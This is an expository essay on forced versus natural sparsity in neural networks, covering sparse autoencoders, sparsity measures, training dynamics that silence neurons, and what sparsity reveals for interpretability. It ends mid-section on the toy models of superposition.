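# Forced and natural sparsity in neural networks, and why the difference matters for interpretability

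## What sparsity means and four places it can come from

A representation inside a neural network is sparse when only a few of its parts are active for any one input. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, value sparse representations because a person can examine a dozen active parts but not ten thousand. If an analysis splits the activity inside a language model into a few active parts per word, the network may work with those parts, or the method may be one that would return a few active parts per word from almost any set of numbers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) raised this doubt about their own findings on a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They said they were agnostic about whether such models really consist of the parts or the parts are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but they leaned slightly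 towards the parts being real because similar ones turned up in different models.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into a series of vectors, each computed from earlier ones. The numbers in these vectors are called activations. In a simple layer, each activation is the output of a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the previous activations, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron's activation is therefore exactly zero whenever its weighted sum plus bias is negative.

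Some neurons stand for nearly one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers have therefore shifted their focus from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in activation space (the space in which each possible activation vector is a point). There is no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

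The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. If features with directions $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is $a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + \ldots$. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues showed a vision model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. Across ten such examples, the effect was clear in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, separates a weak form of the hypothesis (some concepts are directions) from a strong form (all are), and cites work showing that the strong form is false for some models.

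A layer with $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may have use for many more features than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm if the neighbours are rarely active at the same time.

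The pentagon's features are sparse, but this is hard to see in the two numbers that represent them, because both are usually non-zero whenever any feature is present. If large networks store features this way, their activations are sparse only along the feature directions, which researchers have to find.

### The sparse autoencoder and its ancestry

The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $c$, whose entries are the latents. Its decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of stored directions, one for each latent, and this set of directions is the dictionary. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,

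$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top} c = \sum_i c_i f_i,$$

where training sets the matrix $M$ and the bias $b$, and the direction $f_i$ is row $i$ of $M$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1 .$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the copy of $x$ more accurate. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the latents, so minimizing it pushes small ones to zero. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every $f_i$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents to match, without changing which latents are on. Other designs drop the L1 penalty and use a rule to set latents to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU zeroes every latent below a learned threshold.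 In all of these designs, a person chooses how strongly to enforce sparsity by setting $\alpha$, $k$ or a similar parameter.

SAEs are usually wide. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Researchers hope that for each true feature direction $g_j$, the dictionary contains some $f_k$ close to it. Nobody knows the true directions in advance, so a unit of the SAE may or may not match a feature. "Latent" is therefore a better word for these units than "feature", which many papers use for both.

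The method is much older than language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to short, oriented edges at particular places. They wrote patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of small image templates, and minimised squared error plus a penalty for spreading the activity over many coefficients. The 192 templates started out random. After some 400,000 presentations of 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs, nearly all of them had become localised, oriented edges, much like the cells' preferred stimuli. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused particularly on codes with more templates than the input has dimensions, as is also the case in superposition. Klindt and colleagues trace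 how the method came to be applied to language. In 2012 Murphy and co-workers applied a non-negative form of it to word vectors, and precision on a test of human interpretability rose from 46% for a standard dense method to 92%. In 2021 Yun and co-workers applied sparse coding to the language model BERT. The SAE papers of Cunningham and Bricken followed in 2023, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes interpretability as having adopted Olshausen and Field's programme decades later.

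Olshausen and Field coded photographs and could compare their templates with recordings from real cells. An SAE instead codes the activations of another network that was trained for a different task, so we also need to ask whether that network uses the code.

### Measuring sparsity

A network's activations can be arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, where a unit is a neuron or a latent. Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of sparsity in such a table, as *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) explains. Population sparsity means that few units are active on a given input, so each row is mostly zeros. Lifetime sparsity means that a given unit is rarely active, so its column is mostly zeros. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, which measures sparsity as the fraction of stimuli that a cell responds to, notes that the two agree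 when all cells have the same sparsity. When cells differ, the two can diverge widely. If ten of 1,000 latents are active on each input, each latent might fire on 1% of inputs, or the same ten might fire on every input while the other 990 never fire. The rows are equally sparse in both cases, but in the second the list of active latents carries no information about the input.

The most common measure of sparsity in this field is L0, the average number of non-zero units per input. It is easy to understand, but tiny values can change it greatly. The vector (3, 0, 0, 0) has an L0 of 1, while the nearly identical (3, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an L0 of 4. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, note that L0 treats an infinitesimal value the same as a large one, and they consider it completely inappropriate for noisy data. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern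 Large Language Models* (2025) observes that current language models typically use smoother functions than the ReLU and do not produce exact zeros. An analyst who wants to count active neurons in these models must therefore choose a cut-off, and the count depends on that choice. L0 also has no useful gradient for training, so penalties use L1 instead.

A graded alternative comes from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries,

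$$\mathrm{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 only when a single entry is non-zero, and 0 only when all entries have the same size. On this measure the noisy vector above still scores 0.99. Multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing, since the two norms grow together.

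Every measure of sparsity reflects assumptions about what counts as sparse. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six desirable properties, and only the Gini index, borrowed from the study of wealth inequality, satisfied all six. One of the properties is that joining a vector to a copy of itself should not change its sparsity. The Hoyer measure lacks this property, since it gives (1, 0) a score of 1 but (1, 0, 1, 0) a score of about 0.59. Comparing layers of different widths therefore requires some care.

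### Sparsity depends on the axes

All these measures depend on the axes used to write the vector, so the same vector can be as sparse as possible on one set of axes and as dense as possible on another. The earlier vector (3, 0, 0, 0) has $L_1 = 3$, $L_2 = 3$ and $n = 4$, so its Hoyer score is $(2 - 1)/(2 - 1) = 1$. Rotating the axes with a 4-by-4 matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½ and whose columns are perpendicular can turn it into (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). $L_2$ is still 3, but $L_1$ is now 6, so the score falls to $(2 - 2)/(2 - 1) = 0$. The rotation loses no information, since reversing it recovers (3, 0, 0, 0) exactly.

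In some parts of a network, the coordinates can be changed without changing what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues imagine applying an invertible matrix $M$ to a model's word vectors and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that read them. The two cancel, so the model behaves identically even though its coordinates are completely different, and neither set of coordinates is more correct than the other. They call this a non-privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer (the running vector that its layers read from and add to) also has one. The neurons in a ReLU layer form a privileged basis, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation before it does not cancel with a rotation after it. It therefore makes sense to ask how sparse those neurons are, though features need not line up with them.

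When the basis is not privileged, sparsity can be meaningful only if one fixed set of directions gives sparse codes for many different inputs, since any single vector can be rotated onto an axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why such a set might reflect something real. If two coordinates are always in use together, any rotation of the pair describes the data equally well. But if inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations spoil that pattern, so the axes can be identified from the data. This argument for searching for sparse codes assumes that the pattern is already in the data, and a tool built to return sparse codes will return them whether or not the pattern is there.

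### Four origins

The sparsity that an analyst measures can have at least four sources, and several may be at work in the same network.

People may impose sparsity on the model. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a language model of 1.5 billion parameters trained with a small L1 penalty on its activations, chosen to preserve performance. Over about a million tokens of text, its layers averaged fewer than 30 non-zero activations each. The main attraction was speed, because a computer can skip the zeros. An architectural rule, such as letting only $k$ neurons fire, has a similar effect. The sparsity in such a model belongs to the network, which computes with only those few active units, but the designers chose to make it sparse.

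Researchers may instead impose sparsity on the analysis tool and leave the model untouched. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ returns at most 32 active latents for any input, whether the vectors come from a trained language model or a random-number generator. Olshausen and Field measured this effect early on by running their sparse coding procedure with both the trained templates and the random ones they had started from. They compared the codes by kurtosis, which is high when most values sit near zero and a few lie far out. The trained templates scored 20 and the random ones 7, and they attributed the random templates' positive score to the sparsifying procedure. The random templates served as what would now be called a null model, a deliberately uninformative comparison that a valid measure should score lower. Without that comparison, anyone who saw the sparse-looking code would have attributed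 to the templates sparsity that the penalty had produced.

Sparsity can also come from training dynamics, meaning how gradient descent moves the weights regardless of the data. ReLU neurons in transformers, for example, end up mostly silent even though no one trains them to be sparse. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) found that adding random noise during training also pushes networks towards sparse activity. A neuron that is firmly off blocks the noise, so training lowers the biases. This case is borderline because the loss has no sparsity term, but an experimenter can increase sparsity by adding more noise.

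The remaining source is structure in the data that the network has learned. Klindt and colleagues describe the contents of an image as a long list with an entry for each thing that could appear, so the entry for elephants is 1 if there is an elephant in the scene. Nearly every entry is 0 for any given image, because each image shows few of the things that exist. If a network represents these things separately, its representation is sparse too. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that, under certain conditions, sparse dictionary learning can then recover the individual variables behind the data. The conditions include that the variables are sparse and that the network's compression never maps two different sparse combinations of them to the same point.

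Forced sparsity comes from a penalty, constraint or architectural rule applied to the model or to the tool used to interpret it. Natural sparsity, in the strict sense, reflects structure the network has learned. Some papers use the term more loosely for any sparsity that nobody explicitly enforced, which also includes sparsity produced by training dynamics.

### "Not enforced" does not mean "meaningful"

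Sparsity that nobody imposed may not reveal the network's concepts, and imposed sparsity may reveal them. The loose usage makes it easy to infer that sparsity reveals concepts just because nobody imposed it.

A neuron whose bias has drifted far below zero will rarely fire, whatever its weights respond to. This sparsity is unforced, but by itself it is better evidence about optimisation than about concepts. Forced sparsity, meanwhile, can find real structure. Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm, with its sparsity penalty, on artificial images that each combined a few known components, including some that overlapped. The algorithm recovered the components because the images were sparse in the way the penalty assumed. But forcing sparsity does not guarantee that each neuron will represent one concept. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a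 time, and individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

Hoyer's experiments show that one of the two claims can hold without the other, even within one method. Non-negative matrix factorization describes data as sums of components with no negative numbers allowed, and it usually gives sparse results as a side effect. On one set of face photographs, it found intuitive parts such as mouths, noses and eyes. On another set, whose faces were less carefully aligned, it found whole-face patterns, and on patches of natural scenery it found round blobs. When Hoyer added an explicit sparseness constraint, the method found intuitive parts in these two cases as well, separating the faces into features and the scenery into oriented edges. The results also depended on what was forced to be sparse. On the first set of faces, requiring sparse coefficients instead of sparse components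 produced whole-face patterns.

Hoyer could judge those results by eye because everyone knows the parts of a face. We have no such picture of the inside of a language model, so we need a different standard.

### Faithfulness

That standard is faithfulness, the degree to which a decomposition's parts match what the network represents and uses, beyond rebuilding its activations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper warns that where an explanation carries legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. This warning applies to SAEs because they are usually checked for readability. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a description,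 and then uses it to predict the latent's activity on new text. A high score means that the latent has a describable pattern of firing, but it doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on that pattern.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has captured how the network works either, though bad reconstruction does show that it has missed something. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point with the output of an SAE of 16 million latents. The model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE had clearly missed things the network used. The survey also notes that making a dictionary ever larger and sparser leads to one latent for every data point. Such a dictionary would reconstruct each vector perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would only list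 the inputs, without explaining what they have in common or how the network treats them.

For these reasons Zhao regards an SAE as a feature proposal, which still needs causal tests that change a latent and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Bricken and colleagues likewise ask that a latent's downstream effects be consistent with the conditions that activate it. They also worried that some classical dictionary-learning methods, which solve a long search problem for each input, might be "too strong" and extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. Such a feature could be sparse, readable and present in the data, yet play no part in the computation. They preferred the SAE partly because its encoder, one matrix and a ReLU, is about as powerful as a layer of the network under study.

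## Sparse neuron activity that training produces by itself

SAEs are built to produce sparse codes, but a transformer's own neurons can also be sparse without any penalty or rule forcing them to be. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, a language model that fills in missing stretches of web text, and counted the active neurons in its MLP blocks. An MLP block takes the vector for one token (a word or piece of a word), computes a layer of ReLU neurons from it, and outputs the sum of the neurons' contributions. Each block in T5-Base has 3,072 neurons. Before training, about half of them were active on any given token, as expected, since random weights give negative sums as often as positive ones. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons. The densest block averaged 12.0% and the sparsest 1.1%.

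The effect also appeared in vision transformers, on text held out from training, and in layers at every depth, though the first and last few layers were denser than the middle ones. Deeper models were sparser. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active. Widening a model lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number (L0), so the common claim that larger models are sparser is true of wider models only if sparsity means the percentage.

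Li and colleagues ran about 410,000 tokens through a trained T5 to check whether the same few neurons fired every time. In the first block, a few neurons fired on around half of the tokens and 93.5% fired on less than a tenth of the tokens, but every neuron fired at least occasionally. The other blocks showed a similar pattern. T5 therefore has both population sparsity and lifetime sparsity.

### Three controls

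The sparsity may arise because the network has learned sparse structure in its data. To test this, Li and colleagues removed structure from a vision transformer's training data and checked whether the sparsity went away.

The team first tested whether the sparsity came from the labels, since categories such as "truck" organise a set of photographs and the neurons might inherit that organisation. They replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels in ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million photographs, with random ones. Activity fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. When every label was random, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. Sparsity therefore does not require meaningful labels.

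The photographs still had structure, so the next control replaced each one with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser than with real photographs, and the last few became denser. Activity again stayed below 10% in every layer, so the structure of natural images is not necessary for sparsity.

A third explanation compatible with both results is that the sparsity comes from memorisation. A large network can memorise a finite training set even when the set is random, and doing so may take only a few neurons per example. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a network for as many steps as before, but generated a new random image and random label for every example, which left nothing to memorise and no relation between image and label to learn. The first four layers were still sparser than in the ordinary model. In the middle layers, 10% to 20% of neurons were active, which is considerably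 denser than normal but far below the 50% of an untrained network.

Labels, images and memorisation all affected the level of activity, but Li and colleagues conclude that none of them fully explains it. The controls show that sparsity can arise without structure in the data. However, the denser middle layers in the last control suggest that when a model is trained on real photographs, some of its sparsity comes from the photographs.

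### Why the first steps of training lower activity

What the experiments share is gradient descent from random weights, and a short calculation shows why that might be enough. Call a neuron's weighted sum plus bias its pre-activation, $p_i$, and let $v_i$ be the vector of weights through which the neuron affects the output. A network whose last hidden layer uses the ReLU, written $\sigma$, has output $f = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(p_j)$. With squared error $\ell = \tfrac12\|f - y\|^2$ against a target $y$, the gradient for an active neuron $i$ is

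$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = \langle v_i, f - y\rangle = p_i\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(p_j)\langle v_i, v_j\rangle - \langle v_i, y\rangle .$$

At initialization the output weights are random. Assume that they have mean zero, that different neurons' weights are uncorrelated, and that they are independent of the target and of the pre-activations. Averaged over the random draw, the term with $y$ vanishes because $v_i$ has mean zero, and the sum over other neurons vanishes because their weights are uncorrelated with $v_i$. This leaves

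$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] = p_i\,\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2 > 0 .$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers the activation of every active neuron. Intuitively, an untrained network's output is noise unrelated to the target, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to shrink that noise. The result doesn't depend on the target, so training on photographs and training on random pixels should have similar effects here. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

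The proof covers only initialization. After one update the output weights depend on the targets, so $\langle v_i, y\rangle$ no longer averages to zero, and training can instead increase the activation of a neuron that helps produce the right answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on observation for the rest of training. In T5, the share of active neurons keeps falling for a while and then stays roughly level.

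Another gap is that the calculation alone explains why activations shrink, but not why they would cross zero. The downward push is proportional to $p_i$, so it fades as the activation approaches zero.

### Negative weight drift

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this sparsity by following the gradient back to the weights. The gradient for the weight from neuron $k$ in one layer to neuron $i$ in the next is $\partial \ell / \partial p_i$, where $p_i$ is neuron $i$'s pre-activation, multiplied by the activation of neuron $k$, which is never negative after a ReLU. If the gradient on $p_i$ is positive on average, descent therefore lowers the incoming weights. Because all inputs share these weights, an update from one input also lowers the neuron's pre-activation on others, including those where it was only just above zero. More pre-activations then fall below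 zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. The paper calls this negative weight drift and describes it as a self-reinforcing loop.

Shvetsov and colleagues also extend the theorem from the last hidden layer to any layer. For a fixed input, each ReLU either passes a value or blocks it, so all the layers after the chosen one collapse into a single matrix, whose columns replace the $v_i$. These columns may be correlated, but the proof requires only that their inner products are non-negative on average. This holds because two random weight vectors that both give a positive sum on the same input must both point partly along it. The expected gradient is then $\sum_j \mathbb{E}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle\,\sigma(p_j)$. No term in this sum is negative, and the $j = i$ term is positive when neuron $i$ is active. Like the earlier proof, this one strictly holds only at initialization and only for the ReLU. For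 later steps, they argue informally that most of the drift happens early, while the loss is large and the predictions are still wrong.

They trained a five-layer network on inputs and targets drawn independently from a normal distribution. The average weights drifted negative with ReLU and with GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions that resemble it, but not in the first layer. The mechanism predicts this exception because the first layer's inputs are raw data, which can be negative. A general tendency of weights to fall would have affected that layer too.

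The drift did not appear in all of their other experiments. In GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, 89% of the pre-activations were negative when the model used the ReLU, and in most other networks 60% to 80% were. In a ResNet, a type of image classifier, only 44% were negative. The ResNet uses batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs just before the ReLU, and Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that this centring disrupts the drift. Layer normalisation also subtracts a mean, but across the units for a single input. It made little difference in a small MLP, where 69% of the pre-activations were negative with it and 71% without it, so the kind of centring seems to matter. Most recent open language models use RMSNorm, which rescales activations without subtracting a mean and leaves the drift in place.

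To test whether having so many silent neurons hurts performance, the team forced various networks to set levels of sparsity, either with a TopK rule or by shifting pre-activations until a chosen percentage fell below zero. Across 79 combinations of model and sparsity level, average performance was nearly flat at moderate levels and dropped sharply above about 70%, but the networks differed widely. A plain MLP fell to chance at the highest levels, while GPT-nano's loss barely changed, at 3.279 with 11% of activations at zero, 3.277 with 77% and 3.286 with 91%. Versions of GPT-nano with very different numbers of silent neurons had therefore learned to predict text about equally well, so that number is a poor guide to what such a model has learned.

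### Flat minima

Training runs for many thousands of steps after initialization, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, looked for an account that covers all of them. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights at which the loss is low and changes little when the weights move slightly. Gradient descent on small random batches tends to end up in flat minima, because the randomness of its updates knocks the weights out of sharp ones. For a block of ReLU neurons, Peng and colleagues prove that

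$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of active neurons}] = \frac{F}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\|x\|^2 \left(\partial \ell/\partial a\right)^2 \,\middle|\, a > 0\right]},$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $a$ is the activation of a neuron, and the average in the denominator runs over active neurons only. The numerator $F$ is a sum of curvature measures for the block's incoming weights, which they call augmented flatness. Confusingly, a lower value means a flatter minimum.

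For a single token, the gradient on a neuron's incoming weights is $x$ multiplied by $\partial\ell/\partial a$ if the neuron is active, and zero otherwise. The squared length of the gradient on all the incoming weights is therefore the number of active neurons times the average size of one active neuron's term. Peng and colleagues show that under cross-entropy loss the expected squared length is exactly $F$, and dividing by that average gives the equation. The equation applies to deep networks at any point in training.

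The equation holds for dense networks as well as sparse ones, so by itself it cannot explain why sparsity appears, which requires the ratio to fall. When Peng and colleagues tracked both parts of the ratio in vision transformers, $F$ rose during training, especially early on, and the ratio fell only because the denominator rose faster. By this measure, the networks became sparser without becoming flatter. Late in training on ImageNet, the sparsity partly reversed, and Peng and colleagues suspect this was because the normalisation layers were shrinking the inputs. Transformers also apply the same weights to many tokens, so for them $F$ describes an imaginary copy of the network in which each token has its own weights, which is quite different from flatness in the ordinary sense.

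The equation still makes useful predictions. Peng and colleagues changed the architecture to lower $F$, raise the denominator or make neurons more likely to settle where their slope is zero. Together, the changes improved sparsity at inference by at least 36% over ordinary transformers, on both images and text.

Another experiment by Peng and colleagues, more directly relevant to interpretability, separated two properties of a silent ReLU neuron. Its output is zero, and its slope is also zero, so small changes to its pre-activation have no effect. They built activation functions with a flat stretch at a height of 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero, and trained vision transformers with them, adding one of their sparsity-promoting changes to strengthen the effect. In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70% of the slopes became zero, although the outputs on the flat stretch were not zero. Training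 had favoured neurons whose output is unaffected by small changes to the pre-activation, whatever that output is. If ReLU networks work the same way, their neurons output zero partly because that is the height at which the ReLU is flat.

### Sparsity from added noise

Training on noisy inputs also favors neurons that ignore small changes. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct data about small photographs from copies corrupted by random noise. A neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero stays off and blocks the noise. If the pre-activation is close to zero, however, the noise switches the neuron on and off. Because the ReLU removes only the negative half of the fluctuation, the neuron's average output is then too high.

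Bricken and colleagues derived three pressures on the network from the expected loss. These push neurons to be off most of the time, to stay well clear of the threshold whether on or off, and to specialise their weights in different parts of the data so that they do not pass on the same noise. The experimental results matched this analysis. As the noise increased, fewer neurons fired for each input, and the biases all settled near the same negative value. Replacing them with a single shared bias gave nearly the same sparsity and performance.

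The effect also appeared in small GPT-2-style language models with three MLP blocks and noise injected before each. At one noise level, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. These shares stayed low after the researchers removed the noise.

Bricken and colleagues say that their networks did not usually become sparse without noise, which seems to conflict with the T5 result. One of their image classifiers kept 66% of its neurons active without noise. However, their noise-free language models had only 17% to 30% of neurons active, well below the 50% expected from random weights. The two studies differ in architecture, size and task, so their results probably differ because the effect is stronger in some networks than in others.

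They also found that a low share of active neurons can be misleading. When they trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, with noise, it looked sparse because many of its neurons had died, meaning they never fired on any input. Such a network is equivalent to a smaller, dense one.

### Counting silent neurons in current models

Most of this evidence comes from ReLU networks. Current language models, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, mostly use gated blocks, which compute

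$$W_d\big((W_u x) \odot \phi(W_g x)\big),$$

where the $W$s are weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\phi$ is usually SiLU or GELU. The result of the multiplication is the vector of neuron activations.

In *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, Ge (2026) trained a language model of 1.03 billion parameters in which each block had two branches, one gated with SiLU and one using the squared ReLU, which squares the ReLU's output. Both branches received the same inputs and training, and the loss had no term to encourage sparsity. In the squared-ReLU branch, 85.75% of activations were exactly zero, compared with about 0.00% in the gated branch.

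Networks with smooth activation functions may not be using all their neurons. Shvetsov and colleagues started with a vision transformer trained with GELU, in which only 1.5% of activations counted as zero. They replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model briefly. Afterward, 74% of activations were zero, and accuracy fell only from 70.30% to 70.15%. About 70% of the pre-activations had already been negative with GELU, which turned many of them into tiny numbers instead of zeros.

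Some recent language models use the squared ReLU, which outputs exact zeros, so inactive neurons can be counted without choosing a cut-off. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted these zeros because they wanted to save memory by not storing them. In Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, an average of 92.7% of the activations in the squared-ReLU layers were exactly zero, and even the least sparse of 256 batches of text had 91.8%. In a much smaller model they trained, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

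For gated models, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* measures how many activations can be set to zero with little loss of performance, instead of counting the zeros already there. Its top-p procedure keeps the largest entries of a vector until they make up a fraction $p$ of the sum of its absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. With $p = 0.99$, the vector (3, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) keeps only its first entry, so it is 75% sparse. The researchers lower $p$ step by step and record the highest sparsity at which the model retains 99% of its original performance, which they call its critical sparsity.

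Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, though not smoothly. It also depended heavily on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, it was 51% on one test of common-sense reasoning and 83% on another for the same activations. The gate was generally no sparser by this measure than the block's input, even though only the gate's values had passed through the activation function, which one might expect to make many of them negligible.

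Unlike the 2.7% for T5, these numbers measure how many activations an analyst can set to zero before the model's test scores suffer. This procedure could zero out a neuron that matters only on rare kinds of text without changing the average score.

### What the active neurons can tell us

Sparsity that arises without being forced doesn't necessarily reveal concepts. The clearest case is the random-data experiments, where a network trained on random pixels with random labels had no concepts to learn, yet most of its neurons became inactive. So the fact that 97% of a model's neurons are inactive on each word does not show that the other 3% mark the concepts present in that word.

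The gradient calculation explains why many neurons are off, but not which ones stay on for a given input. That depends on how well each neuron's weights match the input, and training shapes those weights to fit the data. When Bricken and colleagues trained on image pixels with enough noise, many neurons came to respond to oriented edges or to spots with contrasting surroundings. The images determined what these neurons responded to, even though the pressure towards sparsity came from the noise. The edge detectors resemble the templates that Olshausen and Field obtained with a sparsity penalty, though this comparison was by eye.

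For language models, the evidence comes from interventions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice and fixed all but the highest-ranked at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, about as many units as a comparable analysis with SAE latents needed. In a second task, the model had to work out which state a city was in and then name that state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. The neurons in Llama's gated blocks are hardly ever at exactly zero, so sparsity here means that few neurons matter for a behaviour, and these need not be the ones with the largest activations.

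Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched the same model for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced predictions together across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of removing these neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Setting the six to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept the six, along with four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and silenced the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. Removing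 any one of the six changed the predictions very little, because their effects largely duplicate one another.

These six neurons are clearly not an arbitrary selection. The search also found thousands of other groups, including some for addition, closing brackets and copying a name from earlier in the text. But such groups accounted for only part of the model's behaviour. On new prompts, Shilov and colleagues could use them to explain the contribution of at least one layer 10.3% of the time, and of at least twelve layers 3.3% of the time. They leave open how many of the remaining prompts depend on computations spread over many neurons and how many on small groups that the search missed.

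## Sparsity that reflects structure in the data, and when it can be recovered

Training can leave most of a network's neurons inactive even on random data, but real data may add further sparsity, because most concepts are irrelevant to most inputs. Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. They presume that they are mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens, yet language models can identify several of them. If a network represents such things separately, its sparsity comes from what it has learned about the world, and an analyst who has the right directions in activation space uncovers that sparsity rather than creating it.

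This argument assumes that networks represent things separately. Klindt and colleagues support the assumption with a theorem by Reizinger and co-workers. Suppose that hidden variables $z$, such as which objects are present, produce an image $g(z)$, and that a classifier's encoder $f$ turns the image into activations. Both functions may be highly nonlinear. According to the theorem, if the classifier reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss and the data form clusters of a suitable kind, then $f(g(z))$ is a linear function of $z$. But the theorem requires as many activations as hidden variables, and it assumes that the variables are dense. In superposition, there are fewer activations than variables and the variables are sparse, so the main evidence about it comes from models small enough to inspect completely.

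### The toy models

Elhage and colleagues built these models to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. For each input they drew $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model compressed the $n$ numbers into $m$ and then tried to restore them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

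Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. The loss has no sparsity penalty.

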